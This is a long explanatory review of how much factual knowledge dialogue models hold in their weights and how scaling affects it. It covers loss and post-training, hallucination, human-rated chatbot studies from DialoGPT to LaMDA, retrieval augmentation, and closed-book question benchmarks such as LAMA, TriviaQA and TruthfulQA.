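# Factual knowledge in the weights of scaled-up dialogue models: the evidence and its reliability

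## Facts held in a chatbot's weights: the basic ideas

A dialogue model is a language model trained to reply in conversation, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, one of these models will answer "Charles Darwin", even with no search engine attached. It computes the answer from billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, rather than looking it up in a table that someone filled in. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed while people use the system. Researchers call the facts that a model can produce from its weights alone parametric knowledge. A closed-book question is a factual question put to a model that has no access to outside text.

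Larger models trained on more text tend to answer more closed-book questions correctly. They also give false answers in the same fluent prose, so readers often can't spot an error from the wording alone. Ten years ago it was far from obvious that scale would help. *A Neural Knowledge Language Model* (2016) argued that training a bigger model on more text would hardly produce a good store of knowledge, and proposed joining the model to a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) then tested how much two models of the day, ELMo and BERT, already held without such a database, using facts such as "Dante was born in ...", and found enough to start a field of research.

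### Predicting the next word

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. This is the definition in the standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026). For the text "Oasis played their first gig at the ...", an example from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), the right continuation is "Boardwalk", the name of a club. To write longer text, the program picks a probable token, adds it to the end, and runs the calculation again.

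CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes training as guessing, checking and updating. The program computes probabilities for the next word and compares them with the actual next word in the text. A method called backpropagation then calculates how to adjust each parameter to make the correct word slightly more probable. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens.

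The size of the error at each word is called the loss. Measured in bits, it is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct word. A model whose parameters capture only English grammar can rule out verbs after "their first gig at the", but thousands of nouns remain. If training has also captured something about where British rock bands start out, and the model spreads its probability evenly over a dozen clubs, including the Boardwalk, the loss on "Boardwalk" is log₂ 12, about 3.6 bits. If the parameters link Oasis to the Boardwalk strongly enough to give that word a probability of 0.9, the loss drops to 0.15 bits. The earlier words in the sentence don't identify the club, so the model can achieve this reduction only if its parameters hold the fact.

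*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats training as data compression under a limit on space. Storing a fact helps the model compress the training text each time that fact comes up, so a fact's frequency affects whether the model stores it. A rule of grammar helps in almost every sentence, a famous fact in many documents, and an obscure fact in a handful. The theory therefore predicts that as a model's capacity grows, it picks up grammar first, then common facts, then rarer ones, and that a small model can fail to hold a fact it met many times in training. The theory rests on a simplified picture of how people produce text, but the small models trained for the paper followed the same order.

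Nothing in the loss refers to truth. If most documents named the wrong club, training would make the wrong club more probable.

### From base model to chat assistant

This first and largest stage of training, called pre-training, produces a base model. A base model continues the text it is given, which often doesn't answer the request. In an example Jurafsky and Martin give from early work with OpenAI's GPT models, a model was prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and it continued with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

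Fine-tuning turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on smaller, selected datasets. In instruction tuning, the examples are requests paired with good responses. In preference alignment, people or other models compare two responses, and training makes the preferred one more probable. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as sums. Together, these stages are called post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes much the same sequence.

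Pre-training uses far more data than post-training. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the developers of Olmo 3 used 5.93 trillion tokens in pre-training and 45 billion in post-training, a ratio of about 130 to 1. An assistant therefore probably learned most of the facts in its weights during pre-training. Fine-tuning has more effect on whether and how it states them.

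Preference training does not reliably teach a model to be right. In one of the preference examples that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the preferred reply to "What is malaria?" is a definition, and the rejected one is an admission of not knowing. In another, the preferred reply states that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies". That is false, but the raters' only alternative was "Yes", which was equally false.

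Chatting with the finished assistant does not change its weights. A fact that a user types can shape the replies in that conversation because it is part of the text the model uses to predict its reply.

### Three meanings of "scaling"

A developer can scale up a model by giving it more parameters, which makes room for more facts. The developer can also collect more training text, which adds facts missing from the smaller collection. Training on the same text several times adds no new facts, but it gives the model more chances to learn each one.

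*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) treats model size and topic frequency as separate influences on factual recall, and *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) studies repeated training text as a scaling problem of its own. Repetition is hard to define, however, because a fact can recur without any document being duplicated. Developers usually delete duplicate documents before training, but if ten newspapers report the same concert in different words, all ten reports will probably remain in the training text.

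A common formula for the average loss keeps parameters and text apart:

L(D, M) ≈ (D/D₀)^(−α) + (M/M₀)^(−β) + ε

D is the number of training tokens and M is the number of parameters. D₀, M₀, α and β are constants that researchers fit to data, and ε is the loss that no amount of scaling removes. Making the model larger without changing the text shrinks only the middle term. However, the formula covers every word in the text, so a model's average loss can fall because it got better at predicting punctuation. *Predictable Confabulations* points out that such laws do not single out factual recall.

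Developers rarely increase a model's parameters without also increasing its training text. Jurafsky and Martin cite a 2022 finding by Hoffmann and colleagues that the best number of parameters and the best number of training tokens both grow roughly as the square root of the computing budget. A developer with a hundred times the computing budget would therefore use about ten times the parameters and ten times the text. If the bigger model then answers more questions, the comparison cannot show which increase was responsible.

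Comparisons between models from different developers are messier still. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. That is 58 times the parameters and at least two and a half times the pre-training text of the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, and the text is different. Developers of closed commercial models keep most of these details secret. Even the parameter count can mislead, since a mixture-of-experts model has both a total count and a smaller active count, the number of parameters it uses for each word. Most studies of factual knowledge vary several of these things at once, which limits what we can conclude from them about causes.

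### What "the model knows it" can mean

"Know" is shorthand that covers three different questions: whether the weights hold the fact, whether the model produces it when someone asks, and whether the user can rely on the answer.

A model can hold a fact and still fail to produce it in a new context. For example, it may correctly fill in "Boardwalk" in the middle of an encyclopedia article on Oasis but fail when a user asks the reverse question, which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Calderon and colleagues call holding the fact "encoding" and producing it in a new context "recall", and they measure the two separately. The earlier *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020), not to be confused with the 2019 paper whose title adds a question mark, examined both how many facts a model could store and whether it could still produce them after a change of wording.

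Relying on a model's answers is a separate problem, because the user has no answer key to check them against. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Any one of them alone would have looked like a stored fact. Or suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other ten wrong in the same confident tone. It has many facts stored, but someone who needs every answer to be right must still check all 100.

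A correct answer also doesn't prove that the weights hold the fact. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) give the example "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model completes with "Sweden". The model may hold the author's birthplace, or only the pattern that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden, which would produce the same answer for an invented person with such a name. The researchers examined 1,209 facts that an older model, GPT-2 XL, had completed correctly and that others had used to study recall. A shortcut of this sort was a likely explanation for 510 of them.

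A model can also work out an answer from other facts it holds, particularly if it generates intermediate text, known as thinking, before it replies. Some correct answers are lucky guesses, which are more likely when there are few plausible alternatives. A blind guess succeeds half the time on a yes-or-no question and about once in 365 tries on a birthday. A correct birthday is therefore much better evidence that a fact is stored than a correct country is. A wrong answer is weak evidence that the fact is missing, since the model may have it in its weights but fail to produce it for that particular question.

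### No sources, and a cutoff date

A database entry can include a note of its source, but a model's weights don't record where a fact came from. Each document in the training text shifts a great many parameters by tiny amounts, later documents shift the same parameters again, and only the resulting numbers remain. A model can output a reference, sometimes a correct one, but it does so by predicting words, so the reference may be false like any other claim it makes. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different title and year, all of them wrong. Two also named the wrong university, one Harvard and the other MIT.

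Developers have to collect text before training a model on it, so the weights also contain nothing about events after the collection ends, a date called the knowledge cutoff. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has a cutoff of September 2024, so its weights were most of a year out of date at release. The cutoff is only a rough guide to what the weights contain, because training text covers subjects unevenly. A model may have good information up to the cutoff on one subject and patchy information from years earlier on another. A search tool can supply newer text, but that text reaches the model with the question and does not enter the weights.

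A model still predicts an answer when asked about something that happened after its training cutoff. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and answers Haruki Murakami. The winner was Jon Fosse. If a model's training text ended that summer, its weights could not hold the October announcement, but Murakami would still be a plausible name to complete the sentence.

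Such an answer is usually called a hallucination, a word whose meaning has changed over time. According to Liu and colleagues, machine translation researchers first used it for output unrelated to the sentence being translated. In work on summaries, it came to cover any statement that the original document did not support, even a true one. Many writers now use it for fluent text that is factually wrong. These meanings can conflict. Suppose a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, is asked where Holmes lives, and replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true, but it counts as a hallucination if the passage is the standard. Closed-book questions come with no passage, so answers have to be judged against the world, and a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The term doesn't imply that the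 model perceives anything, and it applies whether the fact never entered the weights or was stored there but not retrieved.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. People have rated conversations with dialogue models of different sizes, and researchers have put the same factual questions to small and large models. In separate experiments, researchers have controlled exactly what text a model trains on, traced a fact through the network, and asked for one fact in many ways. They have also made mathematical arguments about why errors remain and tested whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Trials with search tools and records of mistakes in real use extend the evidence beyond tests where models answer from their weights alone.

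## Conversations with dialogue models of different sizes, rated by people

Between 2019 and 2022, developers of dialogue models measured progress mostly by paying people to chat with a model, or to read finished chats, and score the replies. Several teams built one model in two or three sizes, so their reports contain some of the earliest evidence of how scale affects chatbots. But the early scores barely reflected whether replies were true, and the teams disagreed about whether bigger models were better.

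### DialoGPT and Meena

In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained a Microsoft model of the same name at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters on 147 million Reddit exchanges, or 1.8 billion words. The model could answer some factual questions without looking anything up. It named George Washington as the first president of the United States and put the boiling point of water at "about 212 F". But when asked which animal has black and white stripes, it replied "A black and white striped cat." In the main test, judges compared pairs of replies to 2,000 Reddit conversations and ranked them for relevance, informativeness and how human they sounded, so a false reply could still rank well on all three.

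Google's Meena was larger, with 2.6 billion parameters, and was trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) whether each reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. They needed the second question because a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" scored 70% on the first. Meena averaged 72% across the two questions, or 79% with extra filtering and tuning, compared with 86% for people.

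These scores depended only slightly on factual accuracy. Raters were instructed to fail a reply that seemed factually wrong, but to judge by common sense, so they would probably catch a claim that the moon is bigger than the sun and miss a wrong birthday for a minor painter.

Adiwardana and colleagues also found that versions of Meena with lower perplexity got higher ratings (R² = 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line fit). Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits. Meena's best perplexity, 10.2, means that the model was on average about as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Larger models usually have lower perplexity, so the result suggested that people would keep preferring larger chatbots.

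### BlenderBot and its invented facts

Results from Facebook's BlenderBot contradicted that expectation. In *Recipes for Building an Open-Domain Chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2021) built three versions, with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters. They pre-trained them on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, then fine-tuned them on smaller sets of conversations that crowdworkers had written to show personality, empathy and knowledge. Raters read two whole conversations side by side and chose which speaker they would prefer to talk to for a long time and which sounded more human.

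The 2.7B model did best on the first question. Raters chose it over conversations between two people 49% of the time, compared with 45% for the 9.4B model and 42% for the 90M model. When Roller and colleagues matched the two larger models directly, the 2.7B model won 56% of the comparisons, even though the 9.4B model had lower perplexity. That margin is small, and in another of their tests a 57 to 43 result over about 140 comparisons was not statistically significant. Raters could probably barely tell the two models apart. A paper by other researchers, *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (2022), used the 2.7B model to save computing, on the grounds that its performance should be close to that of the 9.4B model.

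Requiring longer replies had a far larger effect, though it left the weights unchanged. On the first question, the standard 2.7B model won 50% of the time against Meena. When it had to write at least 20 tokens per reply, it won 75% of the time. *LEGOEval* (2021) repeated the comparison with new raters and got 72%. Both versions of the model had the same weights and therefore held the same facts, so these ratings could change by 25 points with no change in stored knowledge.

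Roller and colleagues discuss facts in most detail in the longer preprint of the same work, *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020). They found it "relatively easy to goad" the models into errors. The 2.7B model described Wojciech Zaremba, an AI researcher born in Poland, as an Italian footballer, and Amon Tobin, a Brazilian electronic musician, as an American singer.

Yet the crowdworkers' conversations contained few errors of this kind. Each one opened with "Hi!" and ran for about 14 turns, so people mostly talked about pets, hobbies and favourite bands, and the models tended to change the subject before discussing a topic in depth. The low error rate is weak evidence about what the weights held, because hardly anyone asked questions that tested factual knowledge.

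The team also built a version of the 2.7B model that fetched text from Wikipedia before replying, and that version described Zaremba and Tobin correctly. Raters liked it less, and it won 61% of its comparisons with Meena on the first question, compared with 75% for the version that didn't fetch text. Roller and colleagues suggest that small talk rarely requires deep knowledge, and that the model sometimes used a fetched passage where it didn't belong.

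### PLATO-XL and the argument for size

Bao, He and colleagues (2021) argued in *PLATO-XL* that larger dialogue models would keep improving if their pre-training suited conversation, though they acknowledged that DialoGPT's middle size had done best in its developers' tests. Because social media threads mix comments from many people, they marked which user had written each comment. Their model, from the Chinese company Baidu, had 11 billion parameters, with separate English and Chinese versions. They claimed that it absorbed common knowledge into its parameters and therefore hallucinated less.

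Each model generated both sides of 50 conversations, each starting from a random topic, and three crowdworkers rated every conversation. The share of English replies with factual errors was 2.4% for PLATO-XL, 12.8% for the 2.7B BlenderBot and 51.6% for the 345M DialoGPT. All the published scores are multiples of 1/250, which suggests 250 rated replies per model. If so, 6 of PLATO-XL's replies and 32 of BlenderBot's contained factual errors.

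Size is only one possible explanation, because the models also differed in training text and design. The Chinese results show how much those differences can matter. An earlier Baidu model with 336 million parameters had an error rate of 5.6%, while a rival model, EVA, had 2.8 billion parameters and an error rate of 35.6%. The scoring rules also exaggerated some gaps. They counted a reply as a hallucination if it was both incoherent and uninformative, so a weak model could accumulate factual errors by producing nonsense that stated no facts.

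When a model supplies both sides of a conversation, there is also no user who wants to know something in particular. Bao and colleagues partly addressed this by having Baidu's own annotators chat with the Chinese version on 20 popular topics. Its error rate rose to 4.2%, still well below the 19.4% of the best commercial chatbot they tried. However, a model's training text is richest on popular topics, so even this test mostly didn't test long-tail facts (those found in few documents).

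### LaMDA: separate scores for facts and conversation

Google's report *LaMDA* (2022) scored factual support separately. The developers trained models with 2 billion, 8 billion and 137 billion parameters and collected 1.56 trillion words of text, nearly 40 times as much as Meena had. Meena's text came from social media alone, whereas half of LaMDA's was public dialogue and the rest included Wikipedia, other web pages and documents about programming.

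The two factual scores differ only in what they divide by. Let N be the number of replies, C the number that make a claim about the outside world, and S the number whose claims an authoritative source supports. Then

groundedness = S/C and informativeness = S/N.

A reply such as "That's a great idea" makes no claim about the world, so it has no effect on groundedness but lowers informativeness. A model that made only one claim in a hundred replies, supported by a source, would score 100% on groundedness and 1% on informativeness. Claims can count towards both scores and still be false, since a source can be wrong.

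Three crowdworkers rated each reply to 784 turns of conversation, and the majority decided. The table gives the results in percent. The last column is calculated from the two factual scores. Dividing informativeness by groundedness gives the share of replies that make a claim, and subtracting informativeness from that share gives the percentage of all replies that make an unsupported claim.

| Model | Makes sense | Groundedness | Informativeness | Replies with an unsupported claim |
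|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, pre-trained only | 76.6 | 45.0 | 29.2 | 36 |
| 8B, pre-trained only | 79.1 | 47.1 | 29.5 | 33 |
| 137B, pre-trained only | 80.2 | 57.9 | 41.3 | 30 |
| 137B, fine-tuned for quality and safety | 92.8 | 67.9 | 50.5 | 24 |
| 2B, fully fine-tuned, with search | 81.8 | 53.0 | 41.8 | 37 |
| 8B, fully fine-tuned, with search | 88.0 | 64.6 | 50.2 | 28 |
| 137B, fully fine-tuned, with search | 92.3 | 73.2 | 62.3 | 23 |

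Among the models that were only pre-trained, groundedness rose with size, and the developers suggest that larger models can memorise more uncommon knowledge. Nearly all of the gain came between 8B and 137B. The 2.1-point difference between the two smaller models could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

The developers also trained the largest model, with 137B parameters, for 3 million steps, but each smaller model for only about half a million. At 256,000 tokens a step, the 137B model processed about 770 billion tokens, a little over a quarter of the whole collection, and the smaller models probably processed far less. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training text. The 137B model also made claims more often, so the share of all replies that contained an unsupported claim fell only from 36% to 30% as model size increased.

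Fine-tuning for quality and safety raised groundedness by another ten points without a search tool. The model learned to predict how crowdworkers would rate a reply. It then generated several candidates for each turn, and the software discarded those with poor safety scores and kept the one with the best predicted quality. The crowdworkers' labels amounted to less than 0.001% of the pre-training data, and the other text used for fine-tuning came from the pre-training collection. Fine-tuning therefore probably did not add many facts. More likely, it changed which replies the user saw, and the better replies drew more often on facts already in the weights.

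LaMDA's developers describe its groundedness as still far below human level, but the people in that comparison could use search tools, which makes it a demanding standard for knowledge stored in a model's weights. The fully fine-tuned LaMDA models scored higher on informativeness than crowdworkers who answered without those tools. The measured human level may underestimate what people with search tools can do, since the crowdworkers had little training and no special incentive to write good replies.

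### LaMDA's case for looking things up

If larger models memorise more of their training text, making models larger could reduce hallucination. The LaMDA paper gives two reasons not to rely on this. Some facts change, such as Rafael Nadal's age or the current time in California, and a model can't learn the new values by memorising old text. Users may also ask about anything in human knowledge, and it may be hard to find enough text and parameters to cover it all.

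Their alternative was to let the model check its drafts. It works as follows:

1. The model drafts a reply from its weights.
2. It then generates a second piece of text, which starts with a marker for either the tools or the user.
3. If the marker is for the tools, the software sends the text as a query to a calculator, a translator and a search system, and adds what they return to the model's input.
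4. The model generates again, producing either another query or a final reply. The software sets a limit on the number of rounds, which was four in the developers' example.

In that example, a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and the draft included a plausible-sounding claim that she had inspired Joan Miró. The dates don't fit, because by the developers' account Miró's active years ended in the late 1960s, before Gascoigne had held a solo exhibition. The model queried the two names together twice. Neither result supported the claim, but the second mentioned that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement. The final reply dropped Miró and mentioned the flower arranging instead.

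The model learned this routine from crowdworkers, who researched the claims in conversations by hand with the same tools and rewrote the ones that needed it, over some 40,000 turns. The benefit was large enough that the 8B model with search had a higher groundedness score than the 137B model with pre-training alone, although fine-tuning for quality accounts for an unknown part of it. At 2B, search and fine-tuning together raised groundedness by eight points, but the model also made more claims, and the share of all replies with an unsupported claim did not fall.

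Even the finished system could contradict itself. In one published conversation, LaMDA replied correctly that Yuri Gagarin did not land on the moon, but two replies later it stated that he had brought back samples of moon rock.

### Stored knowledge against supplied text

Before LaMDA, two studies had more directly compared knowledge stored in a model's weights with knowledge supplied to it. Both used Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of 22,311 conversations between pairs of crowdworkers on 1,365 topics. Only one of the pair, the "wizard", could read relevant Wikipedia passages and share their contents with the other, the "apprentice". These conversations go deeper than chats that start with "Hi!", and raters can check claims against the passages. The collection also reserves some topics for testing, so they don't appear in a model's fine-tuning data, though they may well have appeared in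 its pre-training data.

Zhao, Wu and Xu (2020), in *Are Pre-trained Language Models Knowledgeable to Ground Open Domain Dialogues?*, tested whether a model's weights could replace Wikipedia passages as a source of knowledge. They fine-tuned DialoGPT and OpenAI's GPT-2, each with 345 million parameters, on the conversations alone and compared them with DRD, a dialogue system that received the passages. Four annotators, whom the researchers encouraged to use search engines, judged replies to 500 conversations on familiar topics and 500 on new ones.

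On the new topics, 41.4% of the fine-tuned GPT-2's replies contained correct and relevant-looking knowledge, almost the same as DRD's 42.0%. Zhao and colleagues concluded that stored knowledge could be enough, but GPT-2 matched DRD by attempting to supply knowledge more often. Its replies included some piece of knowledge, correct or not, 74.6% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DRD. Of the replies that did, 55% were correct for GPT-2 and 65% for DRD. GPT-2's mistakes were often in numbers, times and places, such as dating Elvis Presley's move to Nashville to 1926, nine years before he was born.

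DRD was also less fluent and sometimes repeated itself or picked an irrelevant passage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the knowledge came from. The results for DialoGPT are easier to interpret. Before fine-tuning, only 13.8% of its replies on new topics contained correct knowledge. Afterwards 36.0% did, although the fine-tuning conversations rarely or never covered those topics. Most of these facts must already have been in the weights, and fine-tuning made the model more likely to state them. Someone who rated only the original model would have greatly underestimated its knowledge.

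Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, directly asked raters about false content. They tested BART-Large, a model with 400 million parameters whose pre-training text included Wikipedia, both alone and in eight versions that first fetched passages from Wikipedia. Expert annotators judged 100 replies from each version, on topics that were not in the fine-tuning data. They could see the conversation, the human wizard's reply and the passage the wizard had used. For the versions with retrieval, they also saw the fetched document that shared the most words with the reply.

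BART-Large without retrieval gave some false content in 68.2% of its replies and some correct knowledge in 34.1%. The best retrieval version, FiD-RAG, fetched five passages and combined them before writing. It gave false content in 7.9% of replies and correct knowledge in 96.1%.

Each pair of figures adds up to more than 100% because annotators judged separately whether a reply contained some correct knowledge and whether it contained some false knowledge, and a reply can contain both. For example, FiD-RAG's reply about the French footballer Thierry Henry contained his correct year of birth, 1977, and a statement that he was the current manager of Monaco. That statement was true as of the copy of Wikipedia that the system searched, but out of date by the time of the study. BART-Large alone produced a reply in which Henry was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams.

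With 100 replies, a figure like 68.2% has a margin of error of about nine points, so the gap between BART-Large and FiD-RAG is far too wide to be due to chance. Smaller differences in the study could be, such as the one between FiD-RAG at 7.9% and another retrieval version at 9.6%. The annotators were researchers from the lab that built the systems, and the fetched documents on their screens would have shown them which replies came from retrieval. They could mark a reply as "unclear" when they couldn't tell whether it was true, an option that earlier raters mostly lacked.

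BART-Large on its own also scored highest of the nine systems for engagingness, at 85.5%, compared with 78.0% for FiD-RAG. As with BlenderBot, the version with more correct facts was rated less engaging.

Because expert ratings are slow, Shuster and colleagues also introduced an automatic score, Knowledge F1, which measures the word overlap between a reply and the passage that the human wizard used. If P is the share of the reply's words that appear in the passage, and R is the share of the passage's words that appear in the reply, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R). On new topics, BART-Large scored 15.0 alone and 27.8 with FiD-RAG's retrieval, in line with the human ratings. Knowledge F1 is a crude measure of truth, because a reply with a true fact from another passage scores badly, and changing a year of birth from 1977 to 1931 alters only one word and hardly changes the score.

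Shuster and colleagues concluded that hallucination occurs regardless of a model's size or training data, but their evidence shows only that a very large model can still hallucinate. They include a passage in which GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, describes the AI researcher Kyunghyun Cho as a former Go champion and makes other statements that Cho confirmed were false. The annotators rated only one base model, so they could not compare hallucination rates across sizes. The study compared sizes using Knowledge F1 with retrieval switched on, and the score on new topics fell from 21.3 for a 90M BlenderBot to 18.7 for a 3B one. This suggests that the larger model made less use of the text it received, but the score doesn't measure how many facts either model had stored.

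### What later assistants took from this work

For Facebook's *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with BlenderBot and its successor BlenderBot 2, which could search the internet. During the conversation, they marked whether each reply was factually correct and also assessed it for knowledge, consistency and engagingness. BlenderBot 3, released in August 2022 by Meta, as Facebook had been renamed, kept the search tool and had up to 175 billion parameters.

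ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and developers largely stopped training separate chatbots on forum threads. OpenAI had started from a general language model and fine-tuned it for conversation. Google had already moved partly in this direction by training LaMDA on a mixture of dialogue and web text, and a version of LaMDA ran its Bard assistant when that opened to the public in 2023. Soon afterwards, assistants routinely included search tools. To measure what the weights alone contain, researchers replaced open conversation with closed-book questions that have known answers, since these don't depend on a rater happening to raise the right subject.

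Developers first used human ratings to test dialogue models, then to train them through preference alignment. Raters in 2020 preferred the BlenderBot that could not look anything up, so training on preference alone may reward charm at the expense of accuracy. LaMDA's developers had collected separate labels for factual support and used them in training alongside the labels for quality.

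## Factual question tests across models of different sizes

Since 2019, scores on nearly all closed-book tests have risen with model size, and researchers have disagreed about what those scores measure.

### Filling in the blank

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* introduced the first widely used test, LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis). Its questions came from facts stored in databases as triples, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). One hand-written template per relation turned each triple into a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". The model ranked about 21,000 candidate words and scored a point only if the right word came first.

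BERT came in two sizes, with 110 million and 340 million parameters. Both were trained on the same text, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of size. On 34,039 facts from the database Wikidata, the smaller model got 31.1% right and the larger one 32.3%. Two versions of ELMo had 93.6 million parameters each but were trained on different text. The one trained on 800 million words of news scored 4.7%, and the one trained on 5.5 billion words that included Wikipedia scored 7.1%. More parameters and more text each helped only a little at this scale.

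The score of 32.3% compares with 22.0% for a rule that ignored the subject and always gave the most common answer for each relation. BERT's larger version scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as "capital of". On relations where several answers can be right, it scored 24.3%, barely better than the rule. It got 1.4% of birth dates right.

The researchers argued that LAMA gives a lower bound on what a model knows, since another template would sometimes have produced the right answer. For example, when BERT completed "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in", it gave Rome a slightly higher probability than Florence, the correct answer, and so scored nothing. But LAMA can also overstate knowledge, so the score isn't a strict lower bound. According to the review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), BERT could guess some answers from superficial cues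 in the wording, and its accuracy fell steeply when researchers added a negation or an irrelevant statement.

### From gaps to questions

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) asked real questions instead. They used four sizes of T5, a Google model pre-trained to restore missing stretches of web text. They fine-tuned each size on pairs of questions and answers, then tested it on other questions with no documents to consult. Of the three test sets, Natural Questions and WebQuestions contain questions people typed into a search engine, and TriviaQA contains questions from quiz leagues. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the official one.

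| Model | Parameters | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 220 million | 25.9 | 27.9 | 29.1 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 35.9 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 43.4 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 50.1 |
| T5-11B with extra pre-training | 11 billion | 34.8 | 40.8 | 60.5 |

Each step up in size raised all three scores. The model in the last row has the same number of parameters as the one above it, but the researchers continued its pre-training on Wikipedia sentences with names and dates removed. This trained the model to restore the kind of word that answers a trivia question. The extra training added ten points on TriviaQA, more than the step from 3 billion to 11 billion parameters did.

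The scores also understate how often the models were right. Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers to Natural Questions that the software had marked wrong and found that only 62% were actually wrong. One answer gave an actress's full name, Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew, where the official answer was "Kate Mulgrew". Other questions had several right answers or couldn't be answered without a date. Correcting for these problems raised the score from the thirties under strict matching to 57.8%.

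*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on TriviaQA without fine-tuning. Each prompt contained a question, either alone or after one or more solved examples. GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several, whereas the best fine-tuned T5 had reached 61.6%. Scores also rose smoothly with size across the smaller versions of GPT-3.

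*Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on its Gopher models, includes TriviaQA scores for models at the small end of the range. With no examples in the prompt, the 44-million-parameter model answered 0.1% of questions correctly, the 417-million-parameter model 0.7%, and the 7.1-billion-parameter model 19.9%. Adding one solved example raised the two larger models' scores to 5.8% and 31.1%. The example was about something else and supplied no facts for answering the test questions, so some of the earlier failures must have come from the form of the question rather than from knowledge missing in the weights.

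Larger models did not always score higher. Given one example, the largest Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, scored 20.1% on Natural Questions, while the smaller GPT-3 scored 23.0%. DeepMind's researchers suspected that the training text explained the gap, because GPT-3's mixture drew on Wikipedia 50% more. *LLaMA* (2023) reported that a Meta model with 13 billion parameters was competitive with GPT-3 on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, though GPT-3 had more than 13 times as many parameters. Meta had trained its model on about a trillion tokens, compared with about 300 billion for GPT-3.

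### Answers learned from the practice questions

A model fine-tuned on thousands of questions may answer test questions using what it learned from those questions rather than from pre-training. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020) distinguishes two ways this can happen. A test question may paraphrase a training question, or it may have the same answer as an unrelated training question. Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, compared both kinds of overlap with the scores of BART-Large, the model that Shuster and colleagues had used for dialogue. They also adapted a fourth question set, SQuAD, which has much less overlap. All figures are percentages.

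| Question set | Test questions that restate a training question | Test answers also found in training | BART-Large's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 33.6 | 78.7 | 24.9 |
| Natural Questions | 32.5 | 61.5 | 23.0 |
| WebQuestions | 27.5 | 59.3 | 30.0 |
| SQuAD | 1.0 | 24.0 | 1.5 |

BART answered 609 WebQuestions questions correctly, and 604 of those answers had appeared among the training answers. The other five combined words from training answers and from the question.

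The fall to 1.5% probably exaggerates the problem, because SQuAD's questions are also harder. People wrote them while looking at a Wikipedia passage, and many make little sense without it. LAMA includes only 305 SQuAD questions, chosen to stand on their own and have one-word answers. Overlap also doesn't easily explain why larger T5 models did better, since all four sizes trained on the same questions. However, a larger model may have memorised those questions more thoroughly.

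The objection largely does not apply to GPT-3, because its developers had not fine-tuned it on any of the question sets. However, its training text included a vast amount of the web, which has many quiz pages, so that text may have contained some of the same questions.

### Questions on which larger models did worse

A model trained to predict text should also learn the false statements that people often make. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) reasoned that larger models would therefore repeat popular misconceptions more often, and wrote 817 questions to test this. One question was what happens if you smash a mirror. The answer from the smallest GPT-3 they tested was "You smash a mirror", while the answer from the largest was seven years of bad luck. In GPT-Neo/J, a family of open models similar to GPT-3, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

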